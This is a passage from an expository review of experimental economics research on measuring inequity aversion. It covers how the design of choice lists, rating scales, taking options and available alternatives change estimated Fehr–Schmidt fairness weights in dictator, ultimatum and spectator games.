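Economists use similar lists to measure attitudes to risk. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre compared choices row by row, which can separate truncation from a change in behaviour. They used a popular ten-row list designed by Holt and Laury. Each row offers a safer lottery and a riskier one, which has a higher good payoff and a lower bad payoff. The payoffs are the same in every row, but the chance of the good payoff rises until it is certain in row 10. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and the riskier one in the other six. Someone who switches later is averse to risk.

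The 145 participants, students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, answered several versions of the list, most of them with three rows missing. These are the shares who chose the safer lottery in the rows that every version contained:

| Row | Full list | First three rows removed | Last three rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 89% | 91% | 80% |
| 6 | 71% | 76% | 58% |
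| 7 | 34% | 36% | 18% |

The two lotteries in row 7 were identical on both lists, so truncation can't explain why the share in that row fell from 34% to 18%. The fall was statistically significant, and it also appeared when Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre compared each person's answers on the full and shorter lists. Removing the first three rows had no significant effect.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also reject attraction to the middle. In the fourth row, the middle of the full seven-row list, the share choosing the safer lottery ranged from 36% to 97%, depending on which rows were missing. So people were not all drawn to the middle, but a weaker pull is still possible. Removing the last three rows moves the list's midpoint a row and a half towards the start, and the average number of safe choices across rows 4 to 7 fell from 2.91 to 2.53. Removing the first three rows moves the midpoint equally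 far towards the end, and the average rose to 3.02. Both changes are towards the new midpoint, but a pull of constant strength should have made them similar in size, and the first is more than three times the second.

When Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre reversed the order of the rows, removing the same three still cut the share of safe choices in row 7 from 31% to 16%, so position on the page doesn't explain the effect either. The removed rows had the best prospects, and they were also the rows where most people chose the riskier lottery. The experiment can't show which of these features produced the effect, and Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre don't favor either explanation.

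They repeated the exercise with a list adapted from Abdellaoui and colleagues (2011), in which people choose between a coin toss that pays 15 or 5 euros and a sure amount that rises from 5 to 15 euros. This time, removing rows had no significant effect. With about 83 answers for each version, a difference had to be at least roughly 15 percentage points to be significant in the rows where people disagreed most. The largest difference from the full list was 8 points.

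Blanco and colleagues' list for β looks more like this second list, since one option stays fixed while the other improves in steady steps. Yang and colleagues' menus also keep one option fixed. The large effect on the Holt and Laury list is therefore a poor guide to how much deleting rows would change a fairness weight. But it does show that people can change their answer to a row when the researcher removes other rows.

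Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, are less pessimistic about such lists. They found framing effects but concluded that a suitable experimental design can control for them. Measured attitudes to risk depended on the format of the list, but people were still generally risk averse. Discount rates, which measure how strongly people prefer money now to money later, were less sensitive to such details. If fairness weights behave like attitudes to risk, the finding that people on average dislike being ahead is more reliable than any particular estimate of β.

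Price lists for willingness to pay have the same truncation problem. If a buyer would pay 12 and the list stops at 10, the researcher learns only that the buyer would pay at least 10. Researchers have also studied bias in price lists outside the laboratory, for example in a field experiment that Holden, Tione and colleagues (2025) describe in *Elicitation Bias in Multiple Price Lists*.

### Adding a worse offer

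In an ultimatum game, the rows of the list are offers that the proposer could have made, so the responder has a reason to care about them. Maus (2024) compared ultimatum games with different sets of possible offers and found that responders were more likely to accept a somewhat unfair offer when an extremely unfair one was also possible.

Adding a lower offer to the list would lower measured α, as it did in He and Wu's experiment. Measured α depends on the lowest offer a responder accepts, and the lowest offers correspond to the lowest values of α, so adding one extends the range of α downwards.

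But the lower α may come from how responders judge the proposer's intentions and not from the range of the list. An offer of 4 is less harsh when the proposer could have offered 1 than when 4 was the lowest offer allowed. Diaz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) in which responders rejected identical offers more often when the proposer had fairer alternatives.

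### Ratings instead of choices

Diaz and colleagues measured α and β from satisfaction ratings instead of choices. They had 106 students at George Mason University rate their satisfaction with 21 pairs of payments on a scale from 1 to 7. The participant's own payment was always $20, and the other person's rose from $10 to $30. Participants didn't have to give anything up, and there was no point at which to switch between options.

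The two weights are the slopes of the ratings on either side of equality. Suppose someone rates (20, 20) at 6, (20, 10) at 5 and (20, 30) at 3, with the other ratings on straight lines between these. Their rating falls by 0.1 points for each dollar they are ahead and by 0.3 for each dollar they are behind, so β is 0.1 and α is 0.3. Real ratings don't form perfect lines, so Diaz and colleagues fit the best straight line to the 11 ratings on each side, counting equality in both. For the whole sample, they found an α of 0.20 and a β of 0.06. About three quarters of participants gave their highest rating to equal payments, sometimes tied with other pairs.

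The computer picked one pair at random for payment, regardless of the ratings, so participants had no reason to misreport but also no financial reason to answer carefully. To check the ratings, Diaz and colleagues later asked participants to repeat them and paid 25 cents for each one within half a point of the original. More than 60% were. Ratings of this kind go back to Loewenstein and colleagues (1989). For *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*, Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015) collected both ratings and choices from 717 people to compare the two for each person.

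To test the effect of range, Diaz and colleagues had the same participants rate a longer list on which the other person's payment ran from $1 to $39. α was a fifth lower on the longer list, at 0.16 instead of 0.20, and β was 0.07 instead of 0.06. If participants had spread their ratings over the same part of the scale both times, their slopes would have been about half as steep on the longer list. Among the 66 people who gave equality their top rating on every list, neither weight's distribution differed significantly between the two lists.

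A stricter test is whether a person's weight on one list predicts their weight on the other with a slope of 1 and no constant offset, as it should if the two lists measure the same thing. The α estimates were consistent with this, but for β a slope of 1 fitted only with an offset between −0.15 and −0.03. Diaz and colleagues consider such offsets close to zero and conclude that their method is robust. However, the average β among people who preferred equality was only about 0.13. Participants also always saw the longer list after the original one, so some may have reproduced ratings they remembered.

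Even so, there are reasons to expect ratings to depend less on the range. Diaz and colleagues suggest that it helps to estimate each weight from several answers, whereas a choice list relies on a single switching point. Ratings also avoid the truncation that affects choice lists, because a person who strongly dislikes being ahead can express this through a steep slope in their ratings, even on a short list. And because ratings have no switching point, people can't default to switching halfway down the list, although they could still favor the middle or ends of the rating scale.

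Despite these advantages, an α of 0.20 from ratings isn't comparable with one from choices. The Fehr–Schmidt weights are measured in the chooser's own money, while Diaz and colleagues' slopes are in units of satisfaction. Since the participant's own payment never changes, we can't use the ratings to estimate how much satisfaction a dollar of their own is worth, or therefore how much money anyone would give up.

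For the same reason, the ratings can't test Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is below 1, though Diaz and colleagues count their low β estimates as support for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the steepest line that anyone's 11 ratings could produce has a slope of about 0.82, so every participant's β had to be below 1. Comparing a person's α and β is more informative because both are in the same units. Among the 80 people who gave equality their top rating, only 11 had a β larger than their α.

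Diaz and colleagues also varied the relative gap by subtracting $10 from every payment on the original list, which kept the absolute gaps the same but made them larger relative to the payments. The estimate of α stayed at 0.20, and β rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The distributions did not differ significantly, but the stricter test again showed an offset in β, suggesting higher values on the list with lower payments. He and Wu found the opposite for β, which rose in their experiment when relative gaps were smaller. The results may differ because one study used ratings and the other used choices, or because Diaz and colleagues always presented the lower-payment list second. Unlike the original list, the lower-payment list also included a pair in which the other person received nothing.

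## Do absolute gaps, relative gaps or total payoffs drive the answer?

He and Wu found that measured β rises when the same gap is smaller relative to the payoffs, while the ratings that Diaz and colleagues collected suggested the opposite, though less clearly. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts neither result. Adding 80 to every payoff turns a choice between (20, 0) and (13, 13) into one between (100, 80) and (93, 93). Both utilities rise by 80, so someone with a β of 0.35 is still indifferent. Multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies both utilities by 10, so their ranking doesn't change either. But the difference between the two utilities also becomes ten times larger, so if the noise parameter μ stays the same, people pick their preferred option more reliably.

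### Caring about shares

Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a rival model in 2000, in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For any given payoff, they are happiest with an equal share. The gap is 6 in both (10, 4) and (50, 44), but the chooser gets 71% of the total in the first pair and only 53% in the second, so the first is much further from fair. A simple version for two people is

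U = own − b·(own share − 1/2)²

where b is the strength of the dislike of unequal shares. Someone with b = 28 values (20, 0) at 20 − 28 × 0.25 = 13. They are indifferent between that pair and (13, 13), and a researcher who uses the Fehr–Schmidt formula will record a β of 0.35.

If the researcher adds 80 to every payoff, this person's share in the unequal pair falls from 100% to 56%. They then give up less than 0.1 for equality, and their measured β drops to 0.004. A concern for shares therefore shifts β in the opposite direction from what He and Wu found.

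### A falling value of money

An extra pound may also be worth less to someone who is already getting a lot. Suppose a chooser gets utility equal to the square root of their own payoff but still dislikes the gap in pounds. Giving up £7 out of £20 lowers the utility from their payoff by 0.87. If they start with £100, they can give up almost £17 for the same loss of utility, and the gap they remove is still £20. Their measured β rises from 0.35 to 0.83, the same direction He and Wu found.

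This only works if the other person's money keeps its value. If the chooser compares the square roots of both payoffs, the gap between 100 and 80 seems small, and measured β falls to 0.20. The table gives the measured β for four people who are all indifferent between (20, 0) and (13, 13) on the original list:

| What the person cares about | Original payoffs | 80 added to each | Each multiplied by 10 |
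|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff and the gap (Fehr–Schmidt) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Own payoff and own share | 0.35 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| Square root of own payoff, and the gap in pounds | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Square roots of both payoffs | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The explanation in the third row fits He and Wu's result for β better than their result for α. If giving up money matters less at higher payoffs, people should also pay more to reduce someone else's lead, yet measured α did not change. This may not be a serious objection if most people's α was close to zero, because even a doubling would then be hard to detect. A bigger problem is that the explanation requires people to treat the experimenter's money as separate from everything else they own. Otherwise, someone with a few thousand pounds in the bank has little reason to value a pound differently after receiving £100 instead of £20.

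If money matters less to people as payments rise, that could also help to reconcile the two studies. Diaz and colleagues' participants gave nothing up, so the slope of their ratings reflected only how much the gap bothered them. If people care about shares, that slope should be steeper when payments are lower, as it was for β. In He and Wu's choices, the falling value of the money people gave up might have outweighed the same concern. This is speculative, because the change in the ratings was small.

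### Larger stakes and larger gaps

Yang and colleagues tested how well the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts individual choices at different stakes. It predicted better than earlier studies had suggested, and this result was robust to stakes. The model could predict well at both low and high stakes even if the weights changed, because everyone's β could fall by half and the people with the highest β would still be the most generous. However, the working-paper version, *Inequity aversion revisited* (2012), reported that the estimates themselves were robust to the scale of payoffs. This is hard to reconcile with the simple share model, in which multiplying payoffs by 10 cuts β to a tenth.

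The penalty per unit of a gap may depend on the gap's size. *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions* (Bellemare and colleagues, 2008) estimated a more flexible model on a large representative sample of the Dutch population. The dislike of being behind grew with the gap, but each extra unit added less than the one before. If the penalty grew with the square root of the gap, quadrupling the gap would only double the penalty, and a researcher who assumed a straight line would estimate half as large an α from the larger gap as from the smaller one. Adding the same sum to both payoffs would not change the penalty, because the gap would stay the same. The study also found less inequity aversion among young and highly educated people, which suggests that student samples underestimate inequity aversion in the whole population.

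Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the Equality Equivalence Test to test the opposite assumption, that the strength of a chooser's concern for the other person depends only on which of them has more, not on the size of the gap. Under this assumption, the chooser gives the other person's payoff the same weight at (20, 10), (100, 90) and (100, 10). Krawczyk and Le Lec found that the assumption holds "in general", so there may be exceptions for some people or payoffs. If the Dutch result carries over, the assumption is most likely to fail when the chooser is far behind.

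They also found a mix of types similar to the one Kerschbamer found in Innsbruck. The most common types were selfish people and people who care about both the total payoff and the lower payoff, a combination that Charness and Rabin call quasi-maximin. This similarity is weaker evidence for the assumption, because someone whose β falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as the gap grows keeps the same type.

### Equality or a larger total

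A measured β may also include a concern for the total payoff. Suppose a chooser has a Fehr–Schmidt utility but also adds γ (gamma) units for every unit of the total. Solving for the switching point on Blanco and colleagues' list gives

measured β = (β + γ)/(1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.5, someone whose true β is 0.8 has a measured β of 0.65, and someone whose true β is 0.2 has a measured β of 0.35. Concern for the total moves both measured values towards 0.5, the value at which people are indifferent to a one-for-one transfer. People whose true β is above 0.5 would accept a smaller total for the sake of equality, so caring about the total makes them look less averse to being ahead. People whose true β is below 0.5 accept an equal pair only if it has the larger total, so the same concern makes them look more averse.

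The calculation for α has the same problem:

measured α = (α − γ)/(1 + 2γ)

The model has three unknown weights, but two-person choices measure only two. Someone with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5 makes exactly the same choices as someone with α = 0, β = 0.25 and no interest in the total. As long as utility has this form, adding more two-person choices can't separate the motives. The researcher has to rule out one of them by assumption or use choices that affect more than two people.

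An example from Cox and Sadiraj (2012), which Schild (2018), in *Inequality vs Altruism*, reproduces, shows how more people help. The chooser gets 15 whatever happens and picks the payoffs of three others:

| Option | Others' payoffs | Others' total | Sum of gaps from the chooser | Chooser's share of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 38 | 50 | 41 | 23% |
| B | 5, 11, 11 | 27 | 18 | 36% |
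| C | 5, 20, 20 | 45 | 20 | 25% |

Someone who wants the largest total picks A. The Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the gaps when there are several other people, and under it anyone with α at least as large as β picks B. Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts C, because 25% is an equal share among four people. B looks like an odd choice, because moving from B to C gives two people 9 more each and takes nothing from anyone.

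Schild points out that such a choice shows only a person's dominant motive. Someone who picks A may dislike gaps quite a lot and still care more about the total payoff.

### Engelmann and Strobel's challenge

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel used one-shot choices to set these motives against each other. The Fehr–Schmidt model did better than Bolton and Ockenfels's in a direct comparison, but Engelmann and Strobel attribute this to its predictions coinciding with those of maximin, a concern for the lowest payoff. A mixture of maximin, selfishness and efficiency (economists' usual term for a larger total payoff) could account for most of their data, but some important patterns fit neither model of inequity aversion.

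Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that the result depended partly on who took part. Engelmann and Strobel's participants were undergraduates in economics and business administration, who had chosen a field that values efficiency and had learned in their first semester that it is desirable. Fehr and colleagues found a much weaker preference for efficiency among non-economists. They also found that women were more egalitarian than men.

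In an earlier version of the reply, *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, Fehr and Schmidt made the stronger claim that students from other disciplines, adult academics and senior citizens all value equality much more than efficiency. The later claim, that non-economists care less about efficiency than economists do, could be true even if non-economists care about it a good deal.

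### When generosity is free

An experiment at the Max Planck Institute in Jena gives some reason to doubt that efficiency matters mainly to economists. Only about 8% of its participants studied economics or business. Güth, Levati and Ploner (2009), in *Making the World a better Place*, fixed one person's payoff at 6 euros and let that person choose the size of the total, with the remainder going to someone else. Being generous cost nothing. Güth and colleagues varied the range of totals, with 32 choosers for each range. When the other person had no veto, the choices were:

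| Range for the other person's payoff | Gave the minimum | Gave 6 (equality) | Gave the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 euros | 0 | not possible | 21 |
| 7 to 11 euros | 8 | not possible | 15 |
| 1 to 11 euros | 2 | 10 | 15 |

On the widest range, 15 people gave the other person 11 euros, nearly twice what they got themselves, and 10 (31%) chose equality. That share is close to the share in Innsbruck who chose (10, 10) over (10, 13), where equality also cost the chooser nothing. Combining all three ranges, Güth and colleagues estimated that about 44% of choosers were motivated by efficiency, 25% by inequality aversion and 3% by competitiveness.

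The 44% could reflect a concern for efficiency or ordinary kindness. The experiment can't separate the two, because the chooser's own payoff was fixed and every euro added to the total went to the other person. It also doesn't show that people would give up their own money for a larger total. Güth and colleagues suggest that equality matters more when one person can gain only at another's expense, which was not the case here.

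The range of amounts people could give also affected their choices. On the widest range, 29 of the 32 choosers gave 5 euros or more. If people want to get as close as possible to their favourite amount, about 29 should have given 5 when that was the maximum, but only 21 did. On the widest range, 16 people gave 7 or less, so about 16 should have given 7 when that was the minimum, but only 8 did. Both differences were statistically significant, although different people faced each range.

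The number who gave 11 was the same whether or not equality was possible, but people who would have given less behaved differently. When they could not choose equality, many of them did not choose the smallest available gap, although the Fehr–Schmidt formula implies they should. Some may not have cared, since a selfish person has no reason to prefer any of these options, and Güth and colleagues could not rule out random choice over the range from 7 to 11.

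Güth and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to the choices on the widest range. The size of the total had a significant effect, while distance from equality did not. But the model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, and they warn that their results cast doubt on that assumption.

### Fixing the total for the others

Schild's experiment separates kindness from a concern for equality by fixing the recipients' total. In one task, the chooser has 10 units and divides another 10 between two recipients. Giving everything to one recipient earns the chooser a bonus of 1. The bonus falls by 0.2 for each unit moved to the poorer recipient and disappears at (5, 5). Giving up the bonus doesn't raise the recipients' total, so anyone who does it must care about how the money is distributed.

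The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that nobody will give up 0.2 to move one unit between the recipients. The move changes the chooser's average distance from them only by the 0.2 that the chooser loses. Only someone with a β of at least 1 would accept that loss, and Fehr and Schmidt rule out such people. A chooser who evens out the payoffs probably dislikes the inequality between the two recipients, which neither α nor β measures.

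In a second task, Schild fixed both recipients' payoffs, so giving up the bonus could reduce only the chooser's own lead. Comparing a person's choices in the two tasks shows which kind of inequality bothers them. More than half of the 69 participants showed both altruism and inequality aversion, and the aversion was mostly to inequality between the recipients. This suggests that people in experiments with several recipients act partly from impartial inequality aversion, even when their own money is at stake.

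Participants also played a standard dictator game with two recipients. Those who played it first gave away 8% of their money on average, and those who had already done the bonus tasks gave 19%. The order may have mattered, but there were only two sessions for each order, and the two that began with the bonus tasks differed widely, averaging 27% and 13%.

### Inequality aversion that depends on scale

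Under the power mean, scale also makes no difference to how an impartial judge ranks options. A judge who prefers (5, 5) to (8, 3) must also prefer (50, 50) to (80, 30), whatever their value of p. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, drop this assumption. Their motivating example is triage, the sorting of patients when treatment is scarce. Hospitals normally treat the sickest first, but in a disaster they may switch to those most likely to survive.

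Echenique and colleagues score a distribution by a weighted average of people's utilities, using whichever permitted weights give the lowest score. The score is the ordinary average if only equal weights are permitted, and the worst-off person's utility if all weights are permitted. In their main model, the set of permitted weights grows as welfare rises, so the judge gives more priority to the worst-off when welfare is higher.

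In their simplest example, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v)·average + v·lowest

Welfare appears on both sides because it determines the weight on the worst-off person, and that weight in turn determines welfare. The solution is

v = average / (1 + average − lowest)

The unequal pair (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.44 and the equal pair (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, so the judge prefers the equal pair. When every utility is divided by 10, the unequal pair scores 0.054 and the equal pair 0.05, so the judge prefers the unequal pair, a reversal that no power mean can produce.

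A simpler rule would be to maximise the average when welfare is below some threshold and help the worst-off when it is above, but such a rule can contradict itself. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and one ventilator would raise a weak patient's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.32 or a strong patient's from 0.5 to 0.8. If we maximise the average, the strong patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 0.5, which is above the threshold, so we should have helped the worst-off. If we help the worst-off, the weak patient gets it and the lowest chance is 0.32, which is below the threshold, so we should have maximised the average. Requiring v to match on both sides of the equation prevents this.

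The model assumes increasing inequality aversion, which means that a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one must still prefer the unequal outcome after all utilities shrink by the same proportion. Echenique and colleagues also analyse the opposite axiom, decreasing inequality aversion, under which the worst-off get more priority as welfare falls. They connect it with governments that respond to crises by shifting education spending towards vulnerable students.

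Both axioms are proposals about how a society might judge, not findings about how people do judge. A researcher could look for the same pattern by showing spectators a list of payoffs and then the same list with every payoff multiplied by ten. A lower p on the second list would fit increasing inequality aversion, and a higher p would fit decreasing inequality aversion. No change would be hard to interpret, because even the larger payoffs might barely affect how well off the recipients are.

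## What happens when a new kind of option is added?

In a standard dictator game, the least generous option is to give nothing. When researchers also let dictators take money from the other person, far fewer of them give. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts that the chance to take should make no difference to anyone who was willing to give.

### Letting dictators take money

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave every participant $5 and each dictator another $5. A dictator who did nothing therefore finished with $10, and the other person finished with $5. The dictators were undergraduates at the University of Maryland, and each played one of four versions:

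| Version | Dictators | What they could do | Gave something | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | give $0 to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Take ($1) | 46 | give $0 to $5, or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Take ($5) | 50 | give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Earnings | 47 | give or take up to $5, after everyone had worked for their money | 6% | −$1.00 |

A negative mean shows that dictators took more than they gave.

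Giving $2 leads to (8, 7), giving nothing to (10, 5) and taking $1 to (11, 4), so under the formula the three options are worth

8 − β for giving $2

10 − 5β for giving nothing

11 − 7β for taking $1

Someone who strictly prefers giving $2 to giving nothing must have a β above 0.5. For that person, taking $1 is even worse than giving nothing, because it adds $1 to their own payoff but $2 to the gap. Adding the option to take therefore gives them no reason to stop giving.

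The formula predicts that people with a β below 0.5 will give nothing in the baseline and take as much as they can in the other versions. But there aren't enough of them to explain the results. If the 29% who gave nothing in the baseline had all taken $1, the mean transfer would have fallen from $1.33 to $1.04, but it fell to $0.33. The effect on measured weights is just as large. Under the formula, only people with a β of at least 0.5 give anything, so a researcher would put 71% of people in that group using the baseline, 35% using the second version and 10% using the third.

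In the earnings version, the possible payoffs were the same as in Take ($5), but both people had first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity. Two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. No formula based only on payoffs can explain the difference in behavior between the two versions.

List suggests that dictators in the standard game give partly because the game seems to call for a gift, and that adding an option to take changes which social norm applies. He does not conclude that people are simply selfish, since many dictators who could take all $5 did not.

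Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, reports similar experiments. In the one closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Bardsley also found that allowing people to take could reverse their generosity. He suggests that people's view of an option may depend on what else is available, or that giving may be an artefact, something participants do because they think it is expected of them. He thinks his data favor the second explanation. If he is right, a dictator's gift is poor evidence of how much they care about the other person's payoff in any setting.

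### Can a consistent person behave like this?

A person could give when taking is impossible, take when it is possible, and still have one consistent ranking of the outcomes. Cox, List and colleagues (2016) argue in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* that this possibility had been overlooked. They argue that the taking experiments refute convex preferences but are largely compatible with rational choice.

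In the Fehr–Schmidt formula and its main alternatives, preferences are convex, so options along a line get steadily worse the further they are from a person's favorite. Someone whose favorite option is to take $1 should therefore give nothing when taking is impossible, because that is the closest option left. The share who gave nothing in List's baseline should then match the share who gave nothing or took $1 in the second version, but it was 29% in the baseline and 65% in the second version.

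The standard consistency condition, the contraction axiom, requires only that a person who chooses an option from a large set also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Someone who gives $2 when they could have taken $1 must still give $2 when they can't take. But someone who takes the $1 may choose anything once that option is removed.

A small change to the Fehr–Schmidt formula produces such a person. Suppose the penalty for being ahead grows with the square root of the gap, so that

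U = own − 1.2·√(own − other)

In List's baseline, this person values an equal split of (7.50, 7.50) at 7.5 and giving nothing at about 7.3, so they give $2.50. They value taking $1 at about 7.8, so they take it when they can. They dislike unequal payoffs, but once the gap is large, widening it slightly hardly bothers them.

A model of outcomes could therefore explain List's main result, but the explanation is not very plausible. The example works only if the multiplier on the square root is between about 1.12 and 1.32. The share of givers fell by 36 percentage points, so about a third of students would have to fall within that narrow range, which is hard to believe. The person in the example also splits the money equally in the baseline, whereas the median dictator gave $1.

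### A stricter test with children

To test the contraction axiom itself, Cox and colleagues had 329 children aged 3 to 7 in Chicago Heights, Illinois, divide stickers with another child. The two children always got 12 stickers in total, and some of each child's stickers were in a closed box and could not be moved. The full experiment had nine versions, and these four are the most useful for the comparison:

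| Start (own, other) | What the child could do | Stickers the child could end up with | Average kept | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) | give up to 4 | 4 to 8 | 6.51 | 53 |
| (4, 8) | take up to 4 | 4 to 8 | 6.16 | 51 |
| (8, 4) | give or take up to 4 | 4 to 12 | 8.70 | 64 |
| (4, 8) | give or take up to 4 | 0 to 8 | 5.29 | 31 |

The versions in the first two rows have the same possible outcomes, so a child who cares only about outcomes should choose the same way in both. After adjusting for age, sex, race and who ran the session, Cox and colleagues found that children kept 0.40 more stickers when they started with the extra stickers, but this could have been chance (p = 0.064). They repeated the comparison with two other sets of outcomes. The difference was in the same direction in both but was statistically significant in only one. Together, these results are weak evidence that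 children choose inconsistently between versions with the same outcomes.

Comparing the first and third rows shows what happens when taking is added. Of the 64 children who could take, 41 chose an outcome that was also available to the children who could only give. These 41 kept 7.83 stickers on average, while the 53 children who could only give kept 6.51. Cox and colleagues treat this as a violation of the contraction axiom, but the two averages cover different kinds of children. The 53 must include some who would have taken if they could, and the axiom doesn't restrict what those children choose when they can't take.

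Cox and colleagues also compared how often children ended up with exactly 8 stickers, which avoids this problem. Any child who keeps 8 when they could have had more should still keep 8 when more is impossible, so this outcome should be at least as common in the version without taking, but it was significantly less common.

Thirty of the 31 children in the last row kept between 4 and 8 stickers, choices that were also available in the first row. If children cared only about outcomes, these 30 should have kept about as many stickers as the children in the first row. They kept 5.37 on average, against 6.51 in the first row, and the difference was significant. This time, removing the most generous options went along with less generous choices. The weakness of this comparison is that it depends on the adjustment for age, because the older children all played versions of the game in the first three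 rows.

Cox and colleagues report that young children playing for stickers showed patterns of giving and taking very similar to those of university students and a representative sample of Danish adults.

### Consistency around a reference point

Cox and colleagues conclude that rational choice theory must be extended to fit these results. They propose that people judge a choice against a moral reference point, which has one number for each person. The recipient's number is the least they could end up with. The dictator's number is halfway between the least they could end up with and what they start with.

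In the third row of the table, where children start at (8, 4) and can give or take, the reference point is (6, 0). In the first row, where they can only give, it is (6, 4). Leaving the other child with 4 stickers is generous in the third row, where that child could have ended up with none, but it is the most selfish choice in the first row, where 4 is the minimum.

Their new axiom covers cases where options are removed, the original choice remains available and the reference point changes for only one person. If it changes in that person's favor, the new choice must give them at least as much as the original did. Moving from the third row to the first raises the other child's reference point from 0 to 4, so the other child should get at least as much as before. Moving from the last row, where the reference point is (2, 4), to the first raises the dictator's from 2 to 6, so the dictator should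 keep at least as much as before. Both predictions match the results. When the reference point stays the same, the ordinary contraction axiom applies.

The fit with the children's choices is not independent support for the theory, because the same paper introduces both the theory and the experiment. Cox and colleagues also apply the theory to an earlier experiment by Korenok and colleagues (2014), in which people divided $20 from different starting points. Recipients ended up with $4.05 on average when the dictator started with all the money, and $6.31 when the recipient did. The possible outcomes were identical, and the change is in the direction the theory predicts. Cox and colleagues warn that each participant played both roles and was paid for both, which may have affected their choices.

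If this theory is right, fairness weights from two tasks are comparable only when the tasks have similar reference points. Researchers would have to report the starting amounts and the lowest possible payoffs along with the weight. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2022), in *Fairness-based altruism*, also tried to explain why people give when asked but take when they can. They derived a utility function from axioms that allow preferences to depend on context.

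### Giving spectators a button for doing nothing

Spectators are never tempted to take money for themselves, but their choices can still change when a researcher adds a separate option to leave things as they are. Telle and Tjøtta (2023) tested this in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* with 206 spectators in the United States, recruited through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

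Each spectator decided the payoffs of two workers who had both spent ten minutes on the same task. Both workers had turned down a sure payment of 140 points, worth one cent each, for a lottery with an even chance of 400 points or nothing. One had won and the other had lost.

In the baseline, 106 spectators typed into a box how many of the winner's 400 points they wanted to give to the loser, and they could type zero. The other 100 first had to select "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute". Those who chose to redistribute then saw the same box as the baseline group. Both groups could bring about the same outcomes.

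| | Baseline | With the separate option |
|---|---|---|
| Moved nothing | 12.3% | 38.0% |
| Split the points equally | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Average number of points moved | 169.4 | 101.6 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, here equals the difference between the two workers' amounts divided by their total, so it is 0 for an equal split and 1 when one worker gets everything. The coefficient would have risen further, but 12 people in the baseline gave all 400 points to the loser, which is as unequal as moving nothing, and only one person in the other group did so. Telle and Tjøtta report a similar fall in redistribution in an earlier round of the experiment with a slightly different procedure.

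A model of outcomes alone can't explain this result, because no outcome was added or removed. The total is 400 whatever the spectator does, so under the power mean every spectator with p below 1 should split the points equally in both groups. Random choice doesn't explain the result well either. In a logistic model with several options, listing the same outcome twice doubles the odds that someone picks it. That would have raised the share of spectators who moved nothing from 12.3% to about 22%, well short of the observed 38%.

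Some spectators may have clicked the option to save time, since it let them skip a screen. Telle and Tjøtta can't rule this out, but the reasons people gave afterwards suggest that it wasn't the main cause. Two students who didn't know about the two treatments sorted these reasons into categories. One student judged that 31 of the 38 people who chose not to redistribute had appealed to the rules of the game, for example by saying that both workers had knowingly gambled. The other student counted 33. In the baseline, the students judged that 11 or 12 of the 13 people who moved nothing gave reasons of this kind. People may have thought of their reasons after making the choice.

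Telle and Tjøtta conclude that either people's preferences for redistribution are unstable and depend heavily on context, or their choices in such tasks do not directly reveal how much they value equality. The workers' decision to gamble makes the second explanation more plausible. A spectator can dislike inequality and still think it wrong to undo a bet that two people freely made, and a separate option to do nothing may remind them of that objection.

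### When the alternatives reveal intentions

In an ultimatum game, the responder learns something about the proposer from the other offers the proposer could have made. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, showed this with small ultimatum games in which the proposer chose between two offers. Responders rejected the same offer at different rates depending on the alternative.

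The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't account for what else the proposer could have offered. Accepting 4 out of 20 is worth 4 − 12α to the responder, and rejecting it is worth zero. Suppose a responder rejects 4 when the proposer could have offered 10, but accepts it when the only alternative was 2. A researcher using the formula would calculate an α above a third from the first choice and below a third from the second.

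Falk and colleagues conclude that models based only on material payoffs can't fully capture how people retaliate. But their result doesn't show that attitudes to outcomes are unstable, because a responder might have the same α in both games and also want to punish a proposer who passed up a fairer offer. A model with a separate term for intentions, like the third parameter in Charness and Rabin's full formula, could account for this.

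In *Fairness and the roads not taken*, Sandbu (2007) tested whether the set of options still matters when there are no intentions to judge. He used dictator games, in which the recipient does nothing that the dictator could reward or punish, and allowed only some of the possible divisions. People's choices between the same options reversed systematically when the available set changed. Adding a term for intentions to the formula can't explain these reversals.

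### Making an unfair offer look moderate

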